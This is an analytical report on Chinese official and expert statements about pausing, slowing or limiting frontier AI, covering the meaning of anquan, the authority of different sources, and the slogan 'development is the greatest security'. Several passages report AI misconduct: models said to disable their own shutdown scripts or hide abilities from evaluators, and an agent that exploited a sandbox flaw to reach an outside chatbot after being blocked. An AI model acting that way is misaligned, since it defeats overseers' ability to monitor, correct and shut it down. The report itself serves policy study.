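# China's official and expert statements on slowing, limiting or pausing frontier AI

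## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the words mean

China and the United States are the two main builders of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Since 2023 China's leaders, ministries, Communist Party journals and scientists have said a great deal in public about the dangers of these systems and the need to keep them under human control. They have said much less about slowing or limiting their development. This difference became important in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for a global slowdown and wrote that it would require China's cooperation, as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

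It is hard to tell from quotations in the English-language press whether Chinese statements include anything like an offer to cooperate, because the speakers differ greatly in standing and several key words have more than one meaning.

### Kinds of restraint

People who call for restraint in AI may want any of six different things. A pause halts the training or release of models above some level, either for a set time or until someone meets a condition. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A slowdown reduces the pace at which capabilities advance, without a halt. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) describes such an appeal, reporting that Amodei asked companies to improve their models more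 slowly and that Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. A cap on training compute limits the amount of calculation that may go into a single model. For example, a treaty could forbid any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations.

A red line bars any AI system, whoever builds it, from a particular capability or behaviour, such as copying itself without human approval. A deployment rule governs what a company may offer to the public. China already has one, which requires developers to file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before launching it. A prohibition forbids a whole class of system. An international statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

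A government that supports one of these measures may not support the others. It can endorse a red line against self-copying models and keep training larger models, provided none of them copies itself. A deployment rule still allows a laboratory to train any model and use it in-house. The measures also affect leading and trailing countries differently. A pause at today's level would keep the trailing country behind, whereas a compute cap set somewhat above today's level would let it catch up. This difference matters for China, whose leaders worry about falling further behind the United States. A state may also refuse to restrain itself alone but want a reciprocal limit, which is a restriction it accepts on condition that its rivals accept and observe the same one.

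### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", from accidents, and "security", from enemies and disorder. English has a separate word for each, and translators choose differently. The title page of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest edition of an official catalogue of AI risks and remedies, uses both translations: *anquan* becomes "safety" in the document's title and part of "cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, the standards committee that issued it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the sense open, a practice he explains in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). The translation newsletter ChinAI also uses this double form.

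Whether the word is translated as "safety" or "security" can change a statement's meaning considerably. For years senior Party leaders repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks that, in context, this referred to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though a reader who knows the Western debate would take it as a demand that people be able to control the machine. The national security sense is still in use. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security because advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 published its "safety" framework the next day.

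The surrounding text sometimes helps clarify what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party's Central Committee sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The clause comes in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers from this that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. He could not tell which threats. The official explainer that followed mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a later article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

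The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued in July 2025 that Western analysts were wrong to infer a shared concern from the use of the same word. Its researcher Alex Colville examined a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, which others had read as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. He compared it with standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", come first on the list. Ten of the pledge's signatories had contributed to the standards.

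Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots returned stock text about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's named some and included praise for official efforts. Colville concluded that the Party-state puts political control first when it talks about safe AI.

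Official texts now also address loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This is a technical danger, separate from concerns about political content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, which calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In version 3.0, TC260 described models that had reportedly disabled their own shutdown scripts or hidden their abilities from evaluators.

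Still, the two sides are mostly describing different documents. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that the framework is not binding and that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that the first national AI security standards dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks. The China Media Project therefore has the stronger case about what Chinese companies must do, while its critics are more convincing about what Chinese officials and experts have started to worry about.

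Framework 3.0 uses *anquan* in all these senses. The *anquan* risks TC260 listed in it include models that refuse users' instructions, training data that leads to unlawful output, and "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips. An official who asks for international cooperation on AI *anquan* could mean any of these. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would address only the first, and if the American government interpreted the official's words as a request to lift its export controls, it might be right.

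### The order of authority

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes how Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, and the scholar Michael Swaine ranked the authority of official comment by the issuer's place in the hierarchy. Political rank is different from legal force, however. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described China's AI policy as layers running from binding regulations down to softer measures. A presidential speech outranks a single agency, but it cannot by itself stop a company from launching a product, as the agency's regulation can.

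As the Party's General Secretary, Xi Jinping has the final decision in every policy area, as China Focus notes. His statements commit the whole Party and state to a position, which lower bodies then repeat and fill in. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control, and within two months TC260 had worked that demand and other phrases from the speech into its framework. The speech committed the state to a principle, but it set no threshold and gave no agency the job of deciding when control has lapsed.

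Documents of the Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, and they assign work. The Third Plenum's clause commits the ministries to building some system of oversight for AI *anquan* but leaves its form and timing open. High-ranking documents can still have little content, and so can statutes. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, it added a clause on AI that introduced no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

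A ministry's statement commits only that ministry, within its own field. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over the decisions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Reports often credit such texts to a higher authority than the one that issued them. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government". The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), attributes it more exactly to TC260, which issued it under the CAC's guidance after drafting it with research institutes and companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance and not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure a company against it.

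Spokespersons' answers at press briefings are authoritative evidence of what the government wants to say publicly that day, but they commit it to little beyond a position on the question asked. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the remarks Xinhua carried, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

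The Party's publications explain policy rather than make it. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is a journal directly under the Central Committee (State Media Monitor, 2026), and *People's Daily* is the Committee's newspaper. A *People's Daily* editorial gives the Committee's position, while an article under a scholar's name gives the scholar's own views, published with the Party's permission.

Between them are articles published under pen names. Many of these names are puns on the office that uses them, and the China Media Project has traced one, Zhong Caiwen, to writing groups at the Party's propaganda department and its financial commission. Swaine at first classed such commentaries as quasi-authoritative, but The China Project reports that he later moved the best-known byline, Zhong Sheng, down to the upper end of the non-authoritative category. The same uncertainty applies to two *Qiushi* articles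 that foreign readers may see presented as "China's view". *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), published under the name Qing Yuan in the journal's November 2026 issue, is about the practical challenges of global AI governance. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), published under the name Zhong Yan only on the journal's website, is about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Both bylines look like pen names, and *Qiushi* does not identify the writers. The articles show which arguments the Party is content to circulate, but they do not oblige the state to act on them.

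*Global Times*, a popular tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, does not commit the state to anything. Miller considered nothing in it authoritative, because it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent. Foreign editors quote it anyway because it is quick and quotable. In 2016 *The Guardian* based a headline on a *Global Times* editorial, reporting that "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The paper still has some value as evidence. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such early commentary indicates domestic pressure on the government, which the government has chosen to allow.

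Government advisers and independent scientists cannot commit the state either, but their opinions still matter. Academics tend to fill China's official advisory bodies, while company executives have more of a voice in American policy debates. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chairs the expert committee that wrote a requirement for AI to always be under human control into a set of ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021. Two years later, the same demand appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan calls this an echo, which seems suitably cautious because nobody outside the system can show that one text led to the other. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has warned about extreme risks for years, but he signs international statements only on his own behalf. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance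 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* doubts that much of this influences policy, and notes that academics argue intensely about AI governance while the government has grown cautious and slow to issue new binding law.

### Unofficial dialogues

Many of the scientists' strongest statements come from unofficial dialogues. In a "Track 2" dialogue, experts who do not speak for their governments discuss subjects that governments cannot yet discuss or do not want to. In "Track 1.5", some officials also attend. Participants can propose a limit that no state has endorsed, and governments can learn how the other side's experts would receive it, without political damage. Because the meetings are unofficial, their joint statements bind no government. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Yao and other Chinese scientists have signed statements with Western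 colleagues, including a list of red lines agreed in Beijing in March 2024.

Dialogue results can reach officials in a few ways. The most direct is through participants, who may attend a dialogue one month and advise a ministry the next. Companies are another route. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing text, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a government summit in Seoul. A third route is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a standing body that leading Chinese institutions launched in early 2025 at the French government's AI summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a way for foreigners to engage Chinese experts on shared catastrophic risks.

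According to the China Media Project, two scientists who worked on the content-control standards that Colville criticised had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. These experts therefore work on *anquan* in both senses. Singer, who tends to read the official texts hopefully, also convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts.

### Main statements, 2023 to December 2026

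- October 2023: Xi Jinping launches the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain always under human control.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a summit in Britain, alongside the United States.
- March 2024: Chinese and Western scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing recommend red lines for AI development.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*.
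- September 2024: TC260 issues Framework 1.0, with China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a document, as The Straits Times notes.
- January 2025: Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos of unrestrained AI competition, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported.
- April 2025: The Politburo holds its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.
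- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang argues in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* relates, and China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- 17 July 2026: Xi tells the Shanghai conference that AI should always remain under human control.
- 14 September 2026: The foreign ministry answers Amodei's call for a slowdown, and TC260 issues Framework 3.0.
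- 16 November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes the article by 青原, who sees signs of frontier models slipping human constraints.

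## "Development is the greatest security": the argument against stopping

Chinese opponents of a halt to AI development often argue that halting would be dangerous. Their slogan, "development is the greatest security," comes from regional diplomacy, where Xi Jinping used a version of it almost nine years before it appeared in the AI debate.

### From Asian diplomacy to AI

On 21 May 2014 Xi addressed the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a regional security forum, in Shanghai. The official English text, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (2014), states that "For most Asian countries, development means the greatest security" and calls development the master key to the region's security problems. Xi used "development" to mean better livelihoods, a narrower wealth gap and closer economic integration. The Jamestown Foundation,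 an American research group, interpreted this as a new definition of security, under which Asia's territorial disputes were secondary to trade, where China's rise plainly helped its neighbours.

The claim was therefore limited to most Asian countries, and it concerned growth that neighbours could share, not winning a technological race. Two sentences earlier, Xi had called security "the precondition for development", so even in 2014 he did not treat development as sufficient.

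The idea had been applied to AI by 30 March 2023, a day after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security software company 360, rejected the pause. *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) quotes him as believing that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reports the remark, which Zhou posted on the social media platform Weibo, in a narrower form, saying that failing to develop "these models" would be the biggest risk. Others may have applied the phrase to AI before Zhou. He had a commercial interest in the matter because 360 was building its own language model.

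Zhou had inverted Xi's wording, which made the claim stronger. Even if development is the greatest source of security, some danger may still be worse than a lack of development, just as a plague can be worse than dirty water even if clean water does more for public health than any medicine. But if *not* developing is the greatest insecurity, no danger from AI itself can be as great. Zhou's version therefore assumes an answer to the question that people calling for a pause wanted to ask, which was whether AI could be more dangerous than not developing.

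The stronger version is still in use. In October 2026 Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke, had the words 不发展才是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity", in its headline. Two weeks earlier about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for an international body to coordinate safety standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Gong himself made the milder argument that nobody should demand absolute safety and stand still in the meantime, and the first half of the headline is that AI development must go together with safety.

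### The official formula

The slogan is easy to confuse with "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), the formula that Party and state documents use. That formula tells officials to pursue both goals, without ranking them. Xi illustrated it in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, when he asked that AI, like a horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) explains that development needs speed and that steadiness is its foundation, and adds that without reins the horse may run wild.

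Because the formula does not rank development and security, it neither requires a halt nor forbids one. Officials can favor either goal through their choice of words. The title of *People's Daily*'s *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) describes high-level security as "escorting" high-quality AI development, which gives security a supporting role. The computer scientist Gao Wen's "Development is paramount", from the 2026 dispute over a slowdown, abandons the balance altogether. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, describes the two goals as both reinforcing and competing with each other. The formula has probably lasted because it fits whatever the leadership decides.

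The leadership's decisions seem to depend on how far ahead or behind it thinks China is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017, following China's view of its technological strength and economic position. If this is right, the formula could support tighter limits when Beijing felt secure, but the slogan could not, because under it any loss of development would still be the worst outcome.

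### The argument and its weak points

Put together from the remarks of its supporters, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A country that falls behind in AI becomes vulnerable.
2. Growth and technical capacity pay for safety.
3. People can manage AI's risks while the technology develops.
4. Therefore, limits that hinder development reduce security.

Zhou said that China had to catch up because GPT would raise productivity and with it national competitiveness. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, wrote that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign technology giants dominate the main software frameworks for deep learning. This dependence means that another government can cut off China's access to technology it needs.

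The best objection is that a race can make every state in it less safe. If each state speeds up because its rival might, both end up with more powerful and less tested systems, possibly without either gaining a lead. If one does approach a decisive military advantage, the other has a reason to strike first. And winning the race is of little use to a state that cannot control its own system. The reply is that China cannot end a race by dropping out of it. This is a good reply, but it implies that vulnerability depends on the gap between rivals, regardless of how fast they are all moving.

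The second premise, that growth pays for safety, is partly true. Testing models and securing networks takes money, skilled people and computing power, which a poor or technically weak country lacks. However, growth only makes the money available, and somebody still has to spend it on safety. Capability had kept growing by May 2026, when Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that, in the organisation's own monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety was stagnating.

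Some people in Chinese media, policy, academic and scientific circles also doubt that AI will bring the expected economic development, according to Fu (2025) in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. They think the technology is overhyped and that local governments are wasting resources on it. Development can also create insecurity. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that fear of structural unemployment has risen sharply over two years. As far as he can tell, high-level Party officials share this fear and now also worry about how anxious the public is.

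A supporter can answer that all this calls for better spending, and that a poorer country would handle unemployment worse. Yicai reported in March 2024 that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the technology company Baidu, wanted AI developers to set aside 10 percent of their funds for research on risk. Such a rule would make the premise much more plausible, since without one it rests on the hope that companies will spend on safety what they could spend on competing.

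Chinese experts disagree most about whether people can manage AI's risks while developing it. Gong argues that they can, through "agile governance", in which regulators revise rules quickly as the technology changes, together with ethical rules built into the engineering and monitoring over a model's whole life. Chen Gang, Party secretary of the Guangxi region, told a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian AI ministers in Nanning on 17 September 2026 that one must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. According to Meng Yaxu's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026), one of the meeting's five points of consensus was that risk is no reason to give up developing AI.

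Zhou gave a different reason in 2023. He judged China to be about two years behind GPT-4, which made it "too early" to worry. By his estimate, that reason would have stopped applying in about 2025.

One objection to all these arguments is that danger may arrive faster than the means of managing it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 pause letter and explained why to the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (沈, 2023). He said large models develop so fast that a potential risk can become a real one within weeks. He thought six months of preparation was necessary but too short.

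Xue Lan, who chairs the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, explained at a March 2024 forum why governments are slow. According to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the forum, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he said that every law must go through rounds of argument while the technology keeps advancing. He added that companies do not know what worries the government most, the government does not know what the technology might do, and sometimes both are ignorant of the same things. He also said that guarding against the misuse of AI takes far more resources than misusing it.

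An incident in the United States shows how hard it is to interpret the evidence. 胡 (2026) described it in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, published in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to find the author of a blog post. Its search tool found nothing, and Google and Bing blocked it. The agent then found a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and connected to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the highest alarm within 12 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and the company ended the training run after two and a half hours.

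Supporters of developing and managing AI at the same time can cite those 12 minutes. But OpenAI then paused the training of its newest model for the second time in three months, and a pause is the measure that the slogan is meant to rule out. 胡 concluded that neglecting safety and paying it too much attention both seem unwise, and left open whether AI should slow down.

Agile governance suits harms that people can see and then correct, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, but it is poorly suited to loss of control, in which people lose the ability to correct the system. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, modeled the danger on an AI "Chernobyl" and criticized existing controls for treating AI like an ordinary social risk. He called for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. Li Meng, a former vice-minister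 of science, listed speed first among four goals for AI at the same forum's 2026 meeting, but insisted that AI must never acquire the ability to escape human control, as the foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026) records. Monitoring that usually works is not enough to meet that standard.

The remaining defence of the premise is that the dangerous stage is still some way off. Zhang Yaqin took roughly this view in 2024, saying that the risks were manageable for now but would rise quickly once AI moved from information into physical and biological systems. This view supports continuing development for a while, but not regardless of what happens.

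Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Development can contribute to security even if some limits on it do not reduce security, since a limit may prevent more harm than it causes. The conclusion would follow only if the security lost through slower development were always greater than the security gained through fewer accidents. Zhou asserts this in his version of the slogan but does not argue for it.

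*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps to hide the gap. Falling behind a rival and letting a model escape its sandbox are both losses of *anquan*, so it is natural to treat them as one quantity and assume that a gain in one kind must make up for a loss in the other.

Chinese writers have also argued against the conclusion. The essay *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) holds that controlling AI's safety risks keeps its development steady and healthy, and denies that the pause letter aimed to impede development. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview headed "Better slow than sorry", Zeng argues for making safety the top priority. Supporters of the slogan can accept part of this, since few of them object in principle to China's existing regulation of what AI companies offer the public. They oppose stopping, so their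 conclusion has to be about halts specifically, and it then matters a great deal who is halting.

### A halt by China alone, and a halt by everyone

If China stopped training frontier models and the United States did not, the gap between them would widen every month. China would also give up whatever growth and technical capacity the new models would have brought, which would be needless if people can manage the risks without a halt. All three premises count against a unilateral halt. The danger of falling behind would be enough by itself. Even somebody who thought AI extremely dangerous could refuse to halt on this ground, because American laboratories would go on building the dangerous systems.

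If every leading state stopped at the same time, under terms that really bound them all, none would pull ahead during the halt, so the danger of falling behind would give China no reason to refuse. China might still object to staying behind if it already was, but that is an objection to halting at today's level, and a higher common cap would meet it. The danger of falling behind could also return through cheating, since a state that observes a halt while its rival secretly trains is in the same position as one that halts alone.

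The other two premises still count against a halt by everyone. All the participants would lose some growth, and therefore some of the means to pay for safety. And if people can manage AI's risks while it develops, a halt would achieve little, however many states join.

So two people may repeat the same slogan and disagree about a binding agreement. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but will not let China fall behind could accept a reciprocal limit, while someone who thinks the risks are manageable has no reason to accept even a fair one. Zhou argued in 2023 both that China must not fall behind and that the risks were manageable, so his rejection of the pause letter does not show whether he would still have opposed a pause if American laboratories had agreed to stop.

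*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that countries now compete to define AI risk. Dong says the American emphasis on existential risks from frontier models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. A Chinese reader who agrees may distrust a proposed halt, however even-handed, and suspect that a rival devised it. Dong still considers cooperation essential, but she prefers competition between governance models to a single global agreement.

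### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In policy, the argument appears mainly as targets for adopting AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), released on 26 August, sets out the programme known as "AI Plus", which aims to work AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. More than 70 percent of the relevant users are to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, according to the summary on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, the country is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

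The general requirements in the Chinese text of the opinions also include making AI safe/secure and controllable. That phrase comes last in a list of five principles and has no percentage attached, so it is much harder to measure whether an official has fallen short of it than of the adoption target. Local governments have responded by trying to beat the adoption target. In December 2025 the city of Chongqing published an AI Plus plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), promising to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80 percent in 2027.

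The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues in the same direction. The passages Yang quotes from its outline call for faster innovation in digital and intelligent technology, a deeper and broader AI Plus, and new infrastructure built "moderately ahead" of demand. Meng notes that AI-related industries are to exceed 10 trillion yuan in size by 2030. Even the internet regulator emphasises growth. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, said China would continue to prioritise AI development throughout the plan.

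A general halt to AI would therefore do serious harm to Beijing's plans. A halt to frontier training alone would do less, because most of the targets concern the use of AI, and factories, hospitals and local offices could go on adopting existing models. It would still cause some disruption, since AI Plus also calls for stronger basic models and more computing power, and adoption may slow if the models stop improving. But Yang himself warns against "large-model worship", the blind pursuit of ever more parameters, and wants policy to favour small specialised models that industry can use. Under that kind of strategy, a common ceiling on the very largest training runs would not affect most of the development he hopes for.

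## Human control: what Chinese leaders have told international forums

Chinese officials have domestic targets to meet for the use of AI, but the country's leaders have talked more about controlling it when addressing international audiences. Between July 2023 and July 2026, an ambassador, two vice-ministers, two vice-premiers, the premier and Xi Jinping spoke to such audiences about AI, and most of them asked that it remain under human control. Taken literally, this demand might require a government to stop some frontier training runs. None of the speakers defined control, so it is hard to establish whether they meant it literally.

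### Controllable by whom, and how

"Secure and controllable" translates *anquan kekong* (安全可控). *Anquan* is ambiguous, and so is *kekong* ("controllable"), because it does not identify who does the controlling. In *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's 2026 speech published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. If a ministry switches to Chinese chips so that no foreign government can cut off its supply, its AI becomes more controllable in the last sense, but the models running on those chips are no easier to shut down.

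The longer phrase, "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), makes humanity the controller but leaves open what control requires. It could mean that a person must be able to intervene, as when a doctor overrules an AI diagnosis, that operators must be able to shut the whole system down, or that developers must not build a system that people could not control.

The OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox in September 2026 shows why the choice matters. OpenAI's staff were able to intervene and then shut the agent down, but only after it had contacted an outside chatbot. A rule against building uncontrollable systems would have required OpenAI to find out before training whether the agent could do that.

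Of these requirements, only the rule against building uncontrollable systems would limit the development of frontier AI. Keeping AI "always" under control seems to require such a rule, since a system that escapes and is then caught has not always been under control. However, the remedies Chinese leaders usually propose, such as monitoring and emergency response, mostly deal with systems that already exist.

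### Zhang Jun's stop button, July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain presiding. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke after briefings by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter that spring. Zhang said AI was at an early stage of development and called it a double-edged sword. He proposed five principles for governing it, with ethics first and "safety and controllability" second.

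According to the UN Security Council's English record, Zhang called safety a bottom line and said the world must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". He asked for mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them, and for testing throughout AI's life cycle, so that people could "press the pause button at critical moments".

The word "pause" comes from the English translation of Zhang's remarks. The UN's Chinese-language record has 停止键, a stop button, and another English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also uses "stop". In either translation, he meant a switch that people could use in an emergency. Some might have taken "pause" as a reference to the open letter of four months earlier, but that letter had asked laboratories to halt a whole class of training runs before any emergency arose.

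In his next sentence, which came closer to the letter, Zhang said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". This is the clearest request any of the speakers made for restraint in developing civilian AI, but it is very vague. Almost any powerful technology may have serious negative consequences, so a company could not tell from Zhang's words which models it should not build. He did not suggest that a government should decide.

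Other delegations were more definite. Mozambique's representative told the Council that once credible evidence showed AI to pose an existential risk, states must negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use, but did not explain what would count as credible evidence. Russia's representative, by contrast, opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Zhang supported a coordinating role for the UN but wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. He also accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing the technological development of others, and ended by promising that China would "continue to prioritize development".

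### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley, late 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his keynote to the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson presented it as a response to opportunities and "hard-to-predict risks" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later Zhang Jun sent the text to the UN Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The Initiative has more weight than an ambassador's speech because it carries Xi's authority and China put it before every member of the UN.

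The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions human control in the fifth of its eleven proposals. It makes human control a duty of "R&D entities" and lists it with good engineering practices: making AI more explainable and predictable, improving data, and building technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. A conscientious laboratory might conclude that it must not train a model it could not control. But frontier laboratories are more often unsure whether they could control their next model, and the Initiative contains no rule for that case.

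The same proposal calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with different management for each tier. A red line or threshold would fit easily into such a system, since states could define a top tier and forbid training any model that belonged in it. But China did not define the tiers or propose any consequence for a model that failed a test.

China also asked countries to share AI with the public under open-source terms, which makes the developers' duty difficult to carry out. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the company cannot recall the copies or shut them down. The model is then under human control only in the sense that whoever downloaded it controls their copy, even if that person is a terrorist. China wants to keep AI away from terrorists too, so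 it must mean control by responsible people, but it is unclear how the original developer could guarantee that.

China also declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold others back. This would rule out a limit that stopped latecomers while the leaders kept what they had already built, but not the same limit for every country. Elsewhere in the text, China asked for "equal rules for all countries". It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI that would coordinate work on development, security and governance. The text does not give that institution any power to prohibit.

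Two weeks after the announcement, on 1 November, Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, took the Initiative to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. His audience included delegations from more than 25 countries, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports that Wu asked for a testing system based on risk levels and quotes him as saying, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." The only real change from the Initiative was the use of "we" instead of "R&D entities", which seemed to extend the duty to governments. Wu also repeated the claim to equal rights, according to Reuters, and China Daily (2023) reported that the delegation urged every country to attach equal importance to development and security.

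"Human control" meant more at Bletchley than it had in Beijing. The Belt and Road audience could take it as a general principle of good government, but the Bletchley summit was about the dangers of frontier AI, including the risk that people could lose control of it. China signed the summit's declaration, which committed the signatories to identify shared risks, study them scientifically and develop policies to reduce them. Neither the declaration nor Wu's speech limited what anyone could build.

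### Ding Xuexiang's brakes, January 2025

The next notable statement came from a much more senior figure, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. On 21 January 2025, after addressing the World Economic Forum in Davos, he took a question on AI from the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. Ding replied that AI and other emerging technologies bring "revolutionary transformation", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He then compared AI to a car on a motorway, saying that without control over the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (China Daily, 2025).

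In Ding's metaphor, brakes let the driver accelerate with confidence, so the remark is not necessarily a call to slow down. Somebody who wanted China to build the world's most powerful models as soon as possible could fully agree with it, and would take it as a reason to fund safety research.

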